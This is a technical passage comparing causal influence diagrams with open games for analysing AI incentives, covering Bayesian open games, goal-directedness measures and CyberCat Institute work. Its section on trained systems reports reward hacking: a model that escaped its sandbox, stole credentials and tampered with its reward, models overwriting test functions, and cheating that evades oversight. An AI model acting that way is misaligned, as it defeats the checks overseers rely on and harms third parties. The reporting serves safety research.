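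In the prisoner's dilemma, the players move simultaneously, but a game tree has to put one player first and hide that player's move from the other. Either order works, so the same influence diagram can be turned into two trees. An open game made from one of them keeps that tree's order of moves, although parallel composition could have represented the simultaneous moves directly.

Converting a tree back into an influence diagram requires information that the tree does not contain. Suppose two driverless taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one, and the second sees where the first has stopped. The tree has two branching points for the second taxi, one for each choice the first could have made. To use Hammond and colleagues' procedure, the modeller has to specify whether these points represent the same real-world variable. If they do, "make the second taxi stop at the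 cheap hotel" is one intervention rather than two.

We also cannot start from just any open game. The correspondence with game trees that Hedges announced in 2018 covers only games with no unconnected wires, so we would first have to put any other game into a context.

The loss of causal information is more serious. The two recommender diagrams described earlier fit the same data when a given article always produces the same opinion. Opinions cause the clicks in the first diagram, while articles affect clicks directly in the second. Suppose the utility is the probability of a later click, which is 0.9 after a provocative article and 0.5 after a mild one.

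Both diagrams give the same tree, which branches on the article, continues to the only possible opinion, and ends with a utility of 0.9 or 0.5. They therefore also give the same open game. But the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions only in the first diagram, so we can't tell from the tree alone whether the incentive exists. If we convert the tree back into a diagram, the procedure draws an arrow to the utility from every earlier variable, and we can rule out very few incentives from the resulting graph.

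### Adding chance and private information

The trees in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* have no chance moves, so they cannot represent the mouse's icy floor or a recommender's mixture of users. *Bayesian open games*, by Bolt, Hedges and Zahn, adds both chance and private information. It follows the economist John Harsanyi in treating private information as the result of a chance move that only some players observe.

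The hard part is deciding what a context should contain. In the original theory, the state and the continuation are separate. Once chance is involved, a player's observation can be evidence about something hidden that affects the payoff. A context in the new theory therefore has three parts:

- a set Θ of hidden states
- a joint probability distribution over hidden states and observations
- a continuation *k*: Θ × *Y* → 𝒟(*R*), which takes a hidden state and a move and gives a probability distribution over what comes back.

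A player who observes *x* uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs about the hidden state, and then chooses the move with the highest expected payoff. Bolt and colleagues illustrate this with two coins that are biased in the same direction. Each lands on its favoured side 75% of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. The player sees one coin land and has to guess the other. If the first shows heads, there is a 75% chance that both coins favour heads, so the second shows heads with probability

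0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625.

The best strategy is to guess that the coins match.

An earlier attempt at the definition kept the state and the continuation separate, and it failed when three players acted in parallel. How the modeller grouped the players determined whether the first player's context included the correlation between what the other two observed.

Bolt and colleagues also convert some game trees with chance moves. Chance must move first, every path must have the same length, and each later level must belong to one player, who has the same options at every node in that level. We can pad other trees with dummy moves until they meet these conditions, but Bolt and colleagues call this unsatisfactory.

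Causal influence models need little padding, because every path through their trees already contains the same variables in the same order. A structural causal model also lets us draw all the noise at the start, since fixed equations determine everything else from the noise and the decisions. It seems to follow that any causal influence model with finitely many possible values and one decision per agent can be turned into a Bayesian open game with the same best responses. Neither paper states this, but it can be inferred from the two together.

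The restriction to one decision matters because the construction gives each level of the tree its own maximiser. A player who moves twice becomes two players with the same goal, as in the original open games. Open games with agency solve this problem for trees without chance moves, but they rely on choice operators, and Bolt and colleagues say that such operators are not yet well understood in the Bayesian setting.

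### The mouse as an open game

We can build the mouse's situation from four pieces:

- the mouse's decision, with nothing to observe and the moves "left" and "right"
- the ice, a random function from the intended direction to the actual position
- a lottery that places the cheese
- a payoff function that returns 1 if the position and the cheese match and 0 otherwise, with a counit that sends the result back to the mouse.

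As before, the cheese is on the right 90% of the time and the mouse slips 25% of the time. Working backwards from the payoff function through the ice gives the mouse's continuation *k*, with the same values as earlier, *k*(right) = 0.70 and *k*(left) = 0.30.

Strictly, the Bayesian continuation returns a lottery over 0 and 1, and these are the averages that the mouse compares. Argmax returns "right". The earlier experiments on the mouse now become changes to *k*:

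| Change to the mouse's world | *k*(left) | *k*(right) | Acceptable moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| The mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left |
| The mouse slips 40% of the time | 0.42 | 0.58 | Right |
| The mouse gets cheese half the time, wherever it goes | 0.50 | 0.50 | Both |

Moving the cheese and making the floor icier produce the same continuation, *k*. In the causal experiment, these changes led to different conclusions, that the mouse wants cheese for its own sake and that it cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese. To reach these conclusions in the open game, we would have to keep the ice and the payoff function as separate boxes, so that we could cut the wire between them and see whether the mouse still responded to the ice.

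### What a selection function predicts

The closest link between the two formalisms is an inference from their definitions that no published source appears to make. A selection function specifies how a player's choice varies with the continuation. In Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, an experimenter changes how the world works and checks whether the policy changes. For a decision like the mouse's, changing a mechanism produces a new continuation, which the selection function maps to a new choice. The experimenter should therefore find an arrow from a mechanism to the mouse's policy exactly when changing the mechanism can produce two continuations to which the mouse responds differently.

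Several assumptions of the causal correctness theorem also have counterparts here. Optimal adaptation means the selection function is argmax. Consistent tie-breaking means the player always picks the same move from the same set of acceptable ones. Because the experimenter can change every mechanism, they can produce a wide range of continuations.

The correspondence is imperfect, because the causal method can express a goal only as a variable in the model. Suppose a weather forecaster uses the selection function fix, which accepts only correct predictions. If the model contains only the weather and the forecast, neither variable represents the forecaster's goal of making the forecast match the weather. If we add a variable for whether the forecast was correct, the method can find a decision with correctness as its utility. An open game can express the goal in the selection function without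 an extra variable.

The modeller also assumes a selection function, which an experimenter has to test by measuring how the system responds. As with the thermostat, we can model a mouse that always goes right either as a decision with argmax or as a plain function with no player. If we change the cheese's usual place to the left and give the mouse time to learn, the mouse still gets the cheese 70% of the time under the first model, but only 30% under the second. An open game with argmax is therefore a hypothesis about the mouse, and the table above lists some of its predictions.

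### Can we state the four incentives for an open game?

Value of information is the easiest incentive to compute. We cut the wire that carries an observation to a player and compare the player's best expected payoffs with and without it. The player who sees one of the biased coins guesses the other correctly with probability 0.625. Without that wire the probability is 0.5, so the information is worth 0.125. A mouse that can see the cheese heads towards it and succeeds unless it slips, which gives a success probability of 0.75. Without seeing the cheese, its best success probability is 0.70, so the observation is worth 0.05.

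If there are other players, we have to specify whether they may respond when one player gains information. When the used-car seller described earlier learns the car's quality, we can keep the buyer's strategy fixed or solve the whole game again. We can do both calculations with an open game, but we still have to choose which one to call the value of information. The same choice arises for interventions, as in the job market that Hammond and colleagues analyse in their later work on causal games.

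Response incentives are harder to state. We can check whether every optimal strategy varies with what a player observes, but the definition also covers variables that influence the observation, such as an applicant's race when race affects which school they attend. A context combines everything before the decision into one probability distribution, which can show that race and school are correlated but not that one influences the other.

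A context does not have a definite list of hidden variables. Suppose an experimenter rolls a ten-sided die and puts the cheese on the left if it shows 1. We could record the die as the hidden state and let the continuation compute the cheese's location from it, or we could record the location itself. Bolt and colleagues define contexts so that these two descriptions count as the same context. This is convenient for finding the mouse's best move, which is the same either way, but it means we cannot use the context to work out how the mouse would respond to an intervention on the die.

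The two concepts about control run into the same problem on the other side of the decision, because the continuation hides the intermediate variables. For the recommender, we can make this precise by splitting the decision into two copies, as in the definition of an instrumental control incentive. Let *k*₂(*d*, *e*) be the expected utility if *d* affects the world only through the user's opinion and *e* has all the other effects. The ordinary continuation covers only the case where the copies agree:

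*k*(*d*) = *k*₂(*d*, *d*).

There is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion if, for every optimal decision *e*, some *d* gives *k*₂(*d*, *e*) ≠ *k*₂(*e*, *e*). Consider again the two diagrams that produced the same game tree:

| | *k*(provocative) | *k*(mild) | *k*₂(mild, provocative) | Instrumental control incentive on opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions cause clicks | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
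| Articles cause clicks directly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No |

The first two columns are identical, so we cannot infer the incentive from *k*. To calculate *k*₂, we have to keep the boxes for opinions and clicks separate. String diagrams make this easy because copying a wire is a standard operation. If the system involves chance, both copies must share the same noise, so the boxes should be equations from a structural causal model rather than independent random functions.

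Value of control also requires a separate box, because we have to replace the variable's equation with the best possible one. If the mouse could choose its position without slipping, it would always stand on the right and get the cheese 90% of the time, so control over its position is worth 0.20.

We can therefore state all four concepts for an open game if we keep its diagram and do not reduce the surroundings to a single context. An instrumental control incentive on a variable requires a path of wires from a decision through that variable to the player's payoff. But the graphical criteria for value of information and response incentives rely on d-separation, so someone would have to adapt them to string diagrams that contain players.

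### What each formalism does better

Influence diagrams are better for working out which variables an agent has reason to control, and they can rule out incentives without any numbers. They are also more compact than trees. A tree for 20 yes-or-no variables can have 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million. If each variable has at most three direct causes, an influence diagram needs at most eight table rows per variable, or 160 in total.

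An influence diagram can also reveal parts of a game that we can solve separately. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two decisions in which the diagram contains four smaller games and the game tree contains none. The second player cannot see an earlier chance event, so we cannot separate their decision from it in the tree, but the diagram shows that the event is irrelevant to that player. Solving the parts one at a time never takes longer than solving the whole tree, and in many cases it is exponentially faster.

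Open games are better for describing an unfinished system, because a component has a meaning before we know what it will connect to. They also allow a wider range of players. Bolt and colleagues point out that their theory uses maximisation and Bayes' rule only to define a player. The rules for joining games do not depend on either, so a modeller could include players who make systematic mistakes with probabilities.

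Open games with agency can also represent decisions that arise only after certain moves. In an influence diagram, each decision node is present whatever happened earlier. Converting a game tree into an influence diagram can therefore add situations that never occur, and Hammond and colleagues have to treat as equivalent any policies that differ only in those situations.

A modeller could combine these strengths. Suppose several websites compete for the same users, and the modeller wants to know whether one site's recommender has an incentive to change their opinions. The modeller could represent the market as an open game and work out how the other sites affect the recommender's payoffs. The box for the users could contain a causal model with a separate wire for opinions. The modeller could then calculate *k*₂ for the recommender while holding the other sites' strategies fixed.

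## Do trained AI systems follow the incentives that the models predict?

Trained systems act on some of the incentives in a diagram and not on others, because training does not produce an optimal agent. Influence diagrams, and open games whose players use argmax, describe agents that have already found their best policy. In the earlier example, an optimal recommender shows everyone provocative articles because they get more clicks. A trained recommender has to discover this by trying them. If it starts out showing mild articles and tries a provocative one only once in 10,000 rounds, training may end before it learns that provocative articles get more clicks.

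A trained model can also pursue something it has no incentive to pursue. In Arghal and colleagues' maze experiment, the language model sometimes picked up a key that could not help it reach the goal. This kind of mistake should worry a designer more, because the graphical criteria rule out incentives only for optimal agents.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misunderstand what reward does in reinforcement learning. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust a model's weights. Rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The trained robot may seek out trash without having any concept of reward. Turner concludes that agents trained this way will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake.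 He also argues against treating reward as a utility function, because it shapes the agent and does not represent how good an outcome is.

This is a problem for anyone who draws an influence diagram of a trained system and uses the reward as the utility node. If the robot's reward comes from a device that counts pieces of trash, the diagram gives the robot an incentive to tamper with the counter. On Turner's account, we should expect tampering mainly if the robot happened to do it during training and the reward reinforced it.

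Researchers who analyse incentives do not appear to have answered the essay directly, but their work suggests a reply. Training tends to keep whatever earns reward, so we can use incentives to predict which behaviour training will favour, even if the finished model never represents the reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) also allows for a model that has learned a proxy for the goal its trainers measure. Both sides can therefore accept that reward shapes a model. They still disagree about how often training finds the behaviour that an incentive favours, and about what the model does when its proxy and the reward favour different behaviour.

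A recent Anthropic experiment counts against Turner's first conclusion in at least one case. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments where they knew it could earn reward by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

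However, the result does not support treating the model as an all-purpose maximiser. The model appeared aligned whenever there was no clear grader, or no misaligned action that would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current episode, although an agent maximising its reward over a long period would have reason to do both. It is also unclear from the written reasoning whether the model valued reward itself or something close to it, such as passing tests.

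### Giving a model a reason to cheat

Other experimenters have added a loophole to a training task and measured how quickly a model learns to use it. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model, Qwen3-4B, could earn reward either by solving programming problems or by overwriting the function that tested its answers. In every observed run, it learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it cheated 79% of the time when evaluated afterwards.

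*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes a less successful attempt with models from the same family. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The Qwen models learned to cheat very slowly unless the experimenters explicitly asked them to look for exploits. Both experiments rewarded cheating, so the incentive alone cannot explain the difference. EleutherAI suspects that when these models learn to cheat on one coding problem, they tend not to cheat on others. That would matter less in the other experiment, where the same trick worked throughout.

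This fits Turner's claim that reward can strengthen only behavior a model has already tried. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports the same process in models that graded their own work. The models found an exploit by chance, received a reward for it, and then used the exploit more.

We can also hold the incentive fixed and change the model. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini to cheat on tasks where cheating does little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where it does serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. In a second experiment, the training tasks had no oversight, yet cheating that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The test tasks offered the same opportunities to cheat before and after training, but they were synthetic and similar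 in structure, so the increase may be smaller in more varied work.

### The same opportunities, different models

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often different companies' models cheat in the same 25 scenarios. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. CheatBench, described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, and Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also showed large differences.

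| Benchmark | Lowest rate of cheating | Highest rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| CheatBench | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok) |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 13.9% (a DeepSeek model) |

If models only maximised their scores, every model would cheat whenever it noticed that cheating would raise its score. The spread in cheating rates therefore shows that we cannot predict a model's behaviour from the opportunities in a scenario alone. The rates also depend on which scenarios are used, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time on Gray Swan's tracker and 11% on CheatBench.

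Incentives may still matter despite the spread, because the companies trained their models differently. Gray Swan attributes much cheating to training that rewards a model for passing a check, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. We could represent these differences in an influence diagram by giving each model its own utility, such as the score minus a penalty for dishonesty. But if we choose the penalty to fit the observed rate of cheating, the diagram no longer predicts that rate.

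Differences in ability could also contribute. A model that cannot solve a problem honestly gains more by cheating, while a model that does not notice the loophole cannot use it. To measure how strongly a model responds to an incentive, an experimenter would have to vary the payoff from cheating while keeping the model and the task the same, rather than compare many models at one payoff.

Measured rates of cheating can also be too low. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to look for unprompted cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the results as lower bounds because the language model may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly warns that its figures reflect only what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

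Even a low rate of cheating can matter for a system in constant use. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. A CheatBench researcher told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes help. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while referring to them in their reasoning.

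### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

We can drop the assumption of optimality by asking how much a goal helps us predict what a system does. MacDermott and colleagues did this in 2024 with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. For each level of success that a system could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it pursues the goal. For a single decision *d* made after observing *s*, these policies have the form

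*π_β*(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* E(*U* | *d*, *s*)) / (the sum of exp(*β* E(*U* | *d*′, *s*)) over all options *d*′).

The number *β* represents how strongly the system pursues the utility *U*. At *β* = 0 it chooses at random, and as *β* grows it approaches an optimal policy. The goal-directedness of the system's actual policy *π* is

MEG(*π*) = max over *β* of E_*π*(log *π_β*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)),

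where *n* is the number of options. The formula compares the best prediction based on the goal with a random guess. If there are several decisions, we add up their contributions.

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. The best prediction also gives an 80% chance of going towards the cheese, which requires *β* = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log probability of this prediction is

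0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A random guess gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| Chance of going towards the cheese | Best *β* | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |

The last row describes a mouse that usually avoids the cheese. It gets the same score as the mouse in the second row because the cheese is equally useful for predicting the behaviour of either mouse.

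The measure agrees with incentive analysis in an important case, because a system always scores zero for a utility it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if all the information linking a decision to a distant outcome passes through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. For example, a system that steers next week's events only through tomorrow's must also appear to steer tomorrow's. An evaluator could therefore find evidence of a long-term goal before the long-term outcome occurs.

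They tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares where wind could blow an agent towards a cliff. As they made the agent's policy more random, its score fell towards zero. The score of an optimal agent also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

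The measure would be difficult to apply to language models because it requires running many policies in the environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for large systems. The score also depends on the choice of variables. For example, any system that never randomises gets the maximum score for producing its own actions, so measuring a chatbot's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be informative.

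### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A system can do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including the maximum-entropy one, for not separating the two. They define goal-directedness as

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the system's abilities − random performance).

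Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3.

To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In the tower task, models could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In another test, a model only had to estimate one block's height. The researchers combined the errors from this test with simulated choices of blocks to estimate how tall the model's towers should be. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

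Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. When measuring was part of a larger task, every model took fewer measurements per block than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without doing so.

In influence diagram terms, another measurement has value of information. If two blocks are 8 cm and 8.5 cm tall, measuring each once gives the wrong order about a third of the time, while measuring each 16 times reduces this to about 4%. Extra measurements did not lower the score, so an optimal agent would have taken them.

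But the models may also have been pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained them to give short answers or finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what it could have achieved by fully using its abilities.

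The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable property. But all the tasks used the same simple world of blocks, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

An incentive is most useful to a regulator if it predicts what a system will do in a new environment. Bellot and colleagues ask how far an observer with unlimited data about the system's behaviour in training could predict this. They assume that the system acts optimally according to some causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in training.

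In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which I will call A and B. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The system could have learned either of two causal models that agree about training but disagree about the new patients:

| | A works | B works | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training patients, in both models | 40% | 60% | B |
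| New patients, in one model | 20% | 80% | B |
| New patients, in the other model | 80% | 40% | A |

No amount of data from training can show which model the system has learned, so we cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Its preference for B, measured as the expected difference in success rates, could be as low as −0.4 or as high as 0.8. If *z* is the blood pressure of the new patients, the lowest possible value is

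P_B(*z* and works) + P_A(*z* and fails) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4,

where both probabilities come from training.

We can make a prediction if the new situation was common in training. Suppose 90% of the training patients had this blood pressure, and among them B worked for 90% and A for 20%. The preference for B would then be at least 0.81 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.53, so the system would certainly choose B.

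Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions, which weakens the guarantees. In the original example, the lowest value falls from −0.4 to −0.55 if the system's probabilities can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total. It falls to −0.64 if the system pursues a proxy that registers success in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment works. If we know nothing about how the proxy relates to the real goal, the value is −1 and the data are useless. If the system detects only differences above some threshold, we can rule out a treatment only when the lowest value exceeds that threshold.

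These results are mathematical, and the paper does not test them on a trained model. They help explain why good behaviour in evaluations is limited evidence about behaviour elsewhere. They also support experimenting on a system over just observing it, because data from several environments narrow the range of models it could have learned.

### Players who are almost optimal

Open games can also include imperfect players, through Ghani's definition of a move that is optimal to within *ε*. A recommender that always shows mild articles has a 0.54 chance of a later click instead of 0.74. Its choice is optimal to within 0.10, because raising the lower payoff by 0.10 and reducing the higher one by 0.10 makes both 0.64. *ε* measures how much a player loses but doesn't specify what it does instead, so two almost optimal players can behave completely differently.

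In a sequence of games, an error in a payoff travels backwards to the earlier players. Ghani therefore allows only *short* lenses, whose backward part *u* never increases the difference between two values:

|*u*(*x*, *r*) − *u*(*x*, *r*′)| ≤ |*r* − *r*′|.

The earlier lens that multiplies the next state's value by 0.9 and adds a reward is short, because it turns a difference of 1 into 0.9. A lens that triples values is not short, and three in a row would turn an error of 0.1 into 2.7, which could completely change what the first player does. The condition depends partly on units, since converting dollars to cents multiplies every difference by 100 without changing anyone's preferences.

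If we approximate a game to within *ε* and then approximate the result to within *δ*, the total error is at most *ε* + *δ*. Errors in games played side by side do not add up, because Ghani measures the distance between two pairs of payoffs by the larger of the two differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always gives a player 1 less than defecting, so it is optimal to within 0.5. If we allow both players this much error, all four outcomes are approximate equilibria, and the error for the whole game is still 0.5. If we allow any less, mutual defection is the only approximate equilibrium.

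Games in sequence are harder, and the result can depend on whether we approximate before or after joining them. In the entry game described earlier, all the payoffs are inside the finished game. There are no outside payoffs to change, so approximating the finished game adds no equilibria, however large *ε* is. Suppose we instead approximate the entrant's decision to within 0.5 before joining the games. If the incumbent plans to accommodate, the entrant gets 1 by entering and 0 by staying out, so staying out is now acceptable. "Stay out, accommodate if entered" becomes an equilibrium of the joined game. The two procedures therefore give different equilibria here, which confirms Ghani's doubt that they always agree.

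## What have open games been used for, and what might they offer AI safety?

Researchers have used open games mostly to model markets and blockchain protocols. They have also proposed uses in AI safety, but have built little of what they proposed. Much of this work comes from the CyberCat Institute (Institute for Categorical Cybernetics), a network of researchers formed in 2022 whose members helped develop open games. Others have used open games to model a market in carbon permits, irrigation monitoring in Nepal and the clauses of contracts.

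### The open game engine

The CyberCat Institute's main software is an open-source language for writing games. The institute's *Open Game Engine* describes it as an extension of the programming language Haskell. The user defines each component by listing its inputs, outputs, returns and feedback, which are the four sets *X*, *Y*, *R* and *S* from the definition of an open game. A component can contain plain functions, decisions by named players, or smaller components.

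The user then supplies a strategy for every player and a context, and the engine checks whether the strategies form an equilibrium. In theory the answer is just yes or no, but according to the CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* (2025), in practice the engine also reports each player's move and payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and could not see. If we entered the prisoner's dilemma with both players cooperating, the report would show that each earned 2 and could have earned 3 by defecting.

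The engine does not find equilibria in general, which is much harder than checking them. Suppose each of two players sees one of ten signals and then chooses one of three options. Each player has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 strategies, so there are about 3.5 billion strategy profiles. To check one profile, we only have to compare each player's three options after each of the ten signals, which takes 60 payoffs in total.

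### A staking protocol

The CyberCat Institute's *A Software Engine For Game Theoretic Modelling Part 2* (2022) applies the engine to a simplified version of Ethereum's staking protocol. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions stored as a chain of blocks. Its participants put up money as a stake and earn rewards for helping to extend the chain.

In each episode of the model, a proposer decides whether to add a block and which existing block to attach it to. Two validators then vote for the block they consider the legitimate end of the chain. The next episode determines the rewards. A proposer earns 2 if their block is on the path to the longest chain, weighted by votes, and a validator earns 2 if they voted for a block on that path.

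A single episode is therefore an unfinished game, which open games describe well. The modeller supplies the existing chain as the state and, as the continuation, a function that calculates the next episode's rewards. The engine confirms that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by deviating if everybody else builds on and votes for the end of the chain.

The second analysis assumes that the previous proposer deliberately sent a block late, after the current proposer had added one. The validators then see two candidate blocks, neither with any votes.

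| Candidates for the end of the chain | What the validators do | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| One honest block | Both vote for it | Yes |
| One honest block and one late block | Both vote for the honest block | Yes |
| One honest block and one late block | Both vote for the late block | Yes |
| One honest block and one late block | Each picks one of the two at random | No |

The third row is the problem for the protocol's designers, because validators who vote for the attacker's block have no reason to stop.

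The CyberCat Institute's explanation of the last row, that validators who choose at random may contradict each other and go unpaid, is incomplete. Suppose validators could vote only for the two new blocks and earned 2 for agreeing and nothing for disagreeing. Against someone who tosses a fair coin, either vote would earn 1 on average, so tossing a coin would also be an equilibrium. The engine's answer must therefore depend on another feature of the model, which a user who sees only the verdict would miss. That feature may be that a validator can also vote for an older block, which could be on the winning path whichever new block wins.

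The example shows that the engine can reproduce a known weakness, since researchers had already described this kind of attack on an earlier version of the protocol. It does not show that the attack is profitable, because the attacker's late block is an input to the model, not a decision the engine can check. Open games have no built-in notion of time, and the institute says that protocols in which players choose *when* to act are still a challenge for the engine.

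### From checking equilibria to learning them

To make the engine learn strategies, its developers changed the output at the top of a game from a yes or no to a payoff. An optimiser attached to the top port adjusts the strategy to increase this payoff, just as gradient descent sits on top of a neural network. The lenses evaluate the current strategy by passing values backwards, as in the earlier example of an agent collecting rewards.

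By June 2025, the CyberCat Institute had spent six months on a pilot project with a major airline, where a strategy is a rule for changing ticket prices over time. The institute expects its approach to do better than traditional modelling because connecting flights naturally structure the market into parts. It did not report any results from the pilot.

The modeller can fix one airline's pricing rule and let the other learn the best response, with strong guarantees that the learning will settle. If both airlines learn at once, there are few guarantees, although the institute says the method usually works well. In the penalty kick, for example, play never settles if the goalkeeper and the kicker take turns switching to their best response. The goalkeeper follows the kicker to the left, the kicker switches to the right, the goalkeeper follows again, and so on.

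### Companies that rely on the same AI

The CyberCat Institute's *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) argues for using open games to study what happens when AI systems make economic decisions. It mainly warns that decisions may look independent when they are not, for example if two airlines buy pricing software from the same supplier or thousands of companies consult the same language model.

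As we saw earlier, a single player who controls both moves in the prisoner's dilemma and has to make them match will cooperate. For two airlines that share a pricing program, cooperating means both charging high prices, at their customers' expense.

The evidence so far comes from simple algorithms. The institute cites a 2020 paper in which pricing programs that used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, settled on prices above the Nash equilibrium. In the institute's own research, the effect was sensitive to how the programs were trained and disappeared when they trained independently in simulated markets. This supports the idea that hidden connections matter, but we can infer little from it about language models.

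The institute proposes to simulate markets and supply chains with advanced AI systems as the players, and to use the results to inform regulation. These models would have to be large, since a modern technology product can contain hundreds of thousands of components from ten thousand suppliers. The institute says its methods make models a hundred times faster and cheaper to build, so that modellers can revise them often, but offers no measurements to support that figure.

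The engine already lets the modeller choose a different decision algorithm for each player, and one version connects to a Q-learning program. In 2023, connecting the engine to a language model and studying the institute's most alarming scenario were still only proposals. In that scenario, a single AI system with the wrong goal controls many companies and quietly diverts resources to itself.

### Keeping one machine safe among many

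Master (2023), in *How to stay locally safe in a global world*, which the institute reposted, asks how to guarantee that a machine stays within a set *P* of safe states when other machines can affect it. For a machine on its own, we start with its possible initial states *I* and keep adding every state it could reach next. If ■(*A*) is the set of states that can follow those in *A*, this gives

*I* ∪ ■(*I*) ∪ ■(■(*I*)) ∪ …

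The machine is safe if all of these states are in *P*.

Suppose a pump can be off, slow or fast, and only "fast" is unsafe. On its own, the pump is safe because it only switches between off and slow. But slow pumping can make a nearby sensor read "dry", and a dry reading switches the pump to fast, so the pump is unsafe as part of this system.

Master proposes to find such problems by following every route through the network that starts and ends at the machine. The machine is safe if every route takes its initial states to safe ones. In the example, the route from pump to sensor and back takes "slow" to "fast". Master describes the proof of the method's correctness as only half complete, and the post includes no software.

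The model also makes the problem easier than it is in practice by having each influence depend on the state of only one machine at a time. It therefore cannot directly represent a danger that requires two machines to be in particular states together. A modeller could merge the two machines into one, but that gives up much of the benefit of keeping them separate. Ten machines with ten states each have only 100 states if we count them one machine at a time, but 10 billion joint states.

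### Preferences built into a neural network

The third proposal is to design a neural network so that it provably acts on its designer's preferences, whatever it learns. The CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* (2024) takes the idea from networks that already have certain facts about images built into their structure. For example, a network can treat a cat in the left half of a picture the same as one in the right half, without learning this from data. The institute suggests similarly building in which outcomes a network acts to bring about or avoid.

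This was a pitch for a project that had no funding in March 2024, and the institute had not built such a network. The first step would have been to study how preferences relate to the loss that training minimises. That relationship is complicated, as we saw in the earlier discussion of reward and goals.

The institute also points out that even if the project succeeded, an agent's built-in preferences could only be as safe as its model of the world is accurate, because the agent acts on that model. Suppose a robot's design guarantees that it never chooses an action it expects to hurt someone. If it mistakes a person under a blanket for a pile of laundry, it can hurt the person without violating the guarantee.

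As of December 2025, the CyberCat Institute had filed only these three posts under AI safety on its blog.

### Safeguarded AI

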